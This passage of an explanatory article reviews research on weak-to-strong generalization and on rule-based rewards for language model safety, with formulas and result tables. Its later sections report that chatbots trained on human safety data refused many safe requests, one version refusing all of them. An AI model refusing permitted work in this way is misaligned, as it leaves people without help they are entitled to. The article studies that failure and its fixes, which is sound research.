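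This method gave the best result in all six comparisons, but it uses extra correct labels, which the confidence term does not need. One control is labelled MTL, the usual abbreviation for multi-task learning, which suggests training on both datasets without the selection. With the Qwen supervisor, that control scored 82.6 per cent on BoolQ, against 80.9 for ordinary training and 83.4 for the full method. If that is what the control did, most of the gain on BoolQ came from the additional training.

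Other tests of the confidence term found smaller benefits than the original paper did. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports slight improvements with models from the GPT-2 series. It uses an α of only 0.2 because its batches are small and the term can be unstable within a single batch. The research group EleutherAI tested several changes to the training method on 21 datasets and got mostly negative results. Only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

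### When a student can beat its supervisor

Theory can explain why a student might improve even without the confidence term. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, for squared error and under certain conditions, that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is how far the trained student still differs from the weak labels. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

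The result has a geometric explanation. Suppose the functions available to the student form a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members, and suppose the true function is in the set. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels. The student's squared distance from the truth is then smaller than the weak labels' by at least the squared distance between the student and the labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The functions available to a real network usually don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju also prove a version for weighted averages of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

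The gain therefore depends on the student being unable to copy all the supervisor's errors. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every weak label, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier explanations relied on: greater student capacity, stronger or different regularisation, or training that stops before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors.

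None of this shows that weighting two flawed sources can correct for their errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers weighting weak labels against data from another source when both are biased. It concludes that mixing them generally cannot give a consistent estimator, one that approaches the true function as the data grow. This result is close to what Das and colleagues asserted about label distributions, but it doesn't rule out getting the right label.

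*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the most extensive measurements, covering 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks, all trained with the confidence term. It tests whether students gain more when their mistakes differ from the supervisor's. It measures similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 68 per cent if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their similarity is 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100.

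The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. After allowing for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. Students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for their supervisors.

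The paper also looks at questions that the supervisor got right but the student would get wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on weak labels answered 42.2 per cent of these correctly, which the paper attributes to knowledge acquired from the supervisor. Some of this could instead be ordinary variation between training runs, which can change the answers to borderline questions. The experiments did not test the method without the confidence term, so the results show which pairs of models benefit from the whole method, but not what the term contributes.

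### Turning rules into rewards

Chatbot developers often train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) adds written rules to that reward. OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. "Rule-based rewards" is now also a common name for automatic checks of an answer's correctness or format, like those the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes in the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

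Mu and colleagues break a policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model, the grader, reads each answer and gives the probability that each statement is true. The program also combines these probabilities into five grades, from "ideal" to "disallowed content". The total reward for an answer is

R = R_human + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

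where R_human comes from the reward model, φᵢ is one of the grader's probabilities or combined grades, and wᵢ is its weight. A positive weight rewards a property and a negative one penalises it.

To fit the weights, the program generates four answers to each of several thousand requests and ranks them by the rules. For every pair of a better and a worse answer, it minimises

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

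This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, much like the preference constraints for the simulated footballers. Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, and the grader's probability of disallowed content is 0.9 for the harmful answer and 0.1 for the refusal. With a weight of −w on that property, the totals are 2.0 − 0.9w and 0.5 − 0.1w. The refusal leads by 1 when w is 3.125, and a larger w would not reduce the loss.

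The fitting therefore makes the weights large enough for the rules to override human preferences wherever the rules rank one answer above another, as far as a weighted sum allows. Mu and colleagues check the result on held-out comparisons, but the same rules ranked those answers, so the check cannot reveal a bad rule.

### Why the mixture does not carry over

Rewards also combine differently from likelihoods. Suppose one source prefers answer A with a weight of 0.6, and another prefers answer B with a weight of 0.4. A weighted likelihood gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the weights are rewards instead, a model that maximises only its expected reward always chooses A.

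In practice, this kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best probabilities are then proportional to

p₀ × exp(R/β),

where p₀ is the starting probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If both answers start at 0.5 and β is 0.1, A gets a probability of 0.88. Doubling both rewards raises this to 0.98 although their ratio hasn't changed. The advice weight α sets only the balance between two sources, whereas the weights here also determine how strongly the total reward changes the model.

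### What the rules changed

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from human judgements of helpfulness, another also learned from human judgements of safety, and the third learned from the helpfulness judgements and rules. Researchers on the team rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
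|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules avoided most of the unnecessary refusals that the human safety data caused, but made the model somewhat less safe. All three models scored similarly on four tests of general ability.

An earlier version of the human data was even worse, and produced a model that refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe requests in that version came with a refusal that people had marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals nearly as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding more examples of bad refusals.

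They also set the weights by hand on a smaller chatbot, first to values between −1 and 1 and then to values ten times as large. In the table of these results, the headings for safety and unnecessary refusals appear to be swapped, because the figures contradict the text, so the figures below follow the text.

| Rewards | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Ideal style of refusal |
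|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Rules, small fixed weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, weights ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Increasing the fixed weights made the chatbot safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. The fitted weights gave a better balance and the best style of refusal, though they allowed slightly more disallowed content.

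In another test, Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on the human safety data. The share of safe requests that the chatbot did not refuse rose from 75.3 to 91.7 per cent, while the share of answers without disallowed content fell from 99.3 to 96.2 per cent. The rules largely corrected a consistent bias towards refusal, even though the biased reward stayed in the sum, which makes this test the closest parallel here to advice correcting systematic errors in labels.

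In terms of the weighted objective, a grader's mistakes raise the advice error rate even if every written rule is correct. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged about 94 per cent of the statements correctly on average, and the next largest about 75 per cent. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) selects the most important rules for each example and uses them to label comparisons for training a reward model, so different rules can matter for different requests. But this puts the rules back into training data, which Mu and colleagues had deliberately avoided because a reward model can learn the rules incompletely.
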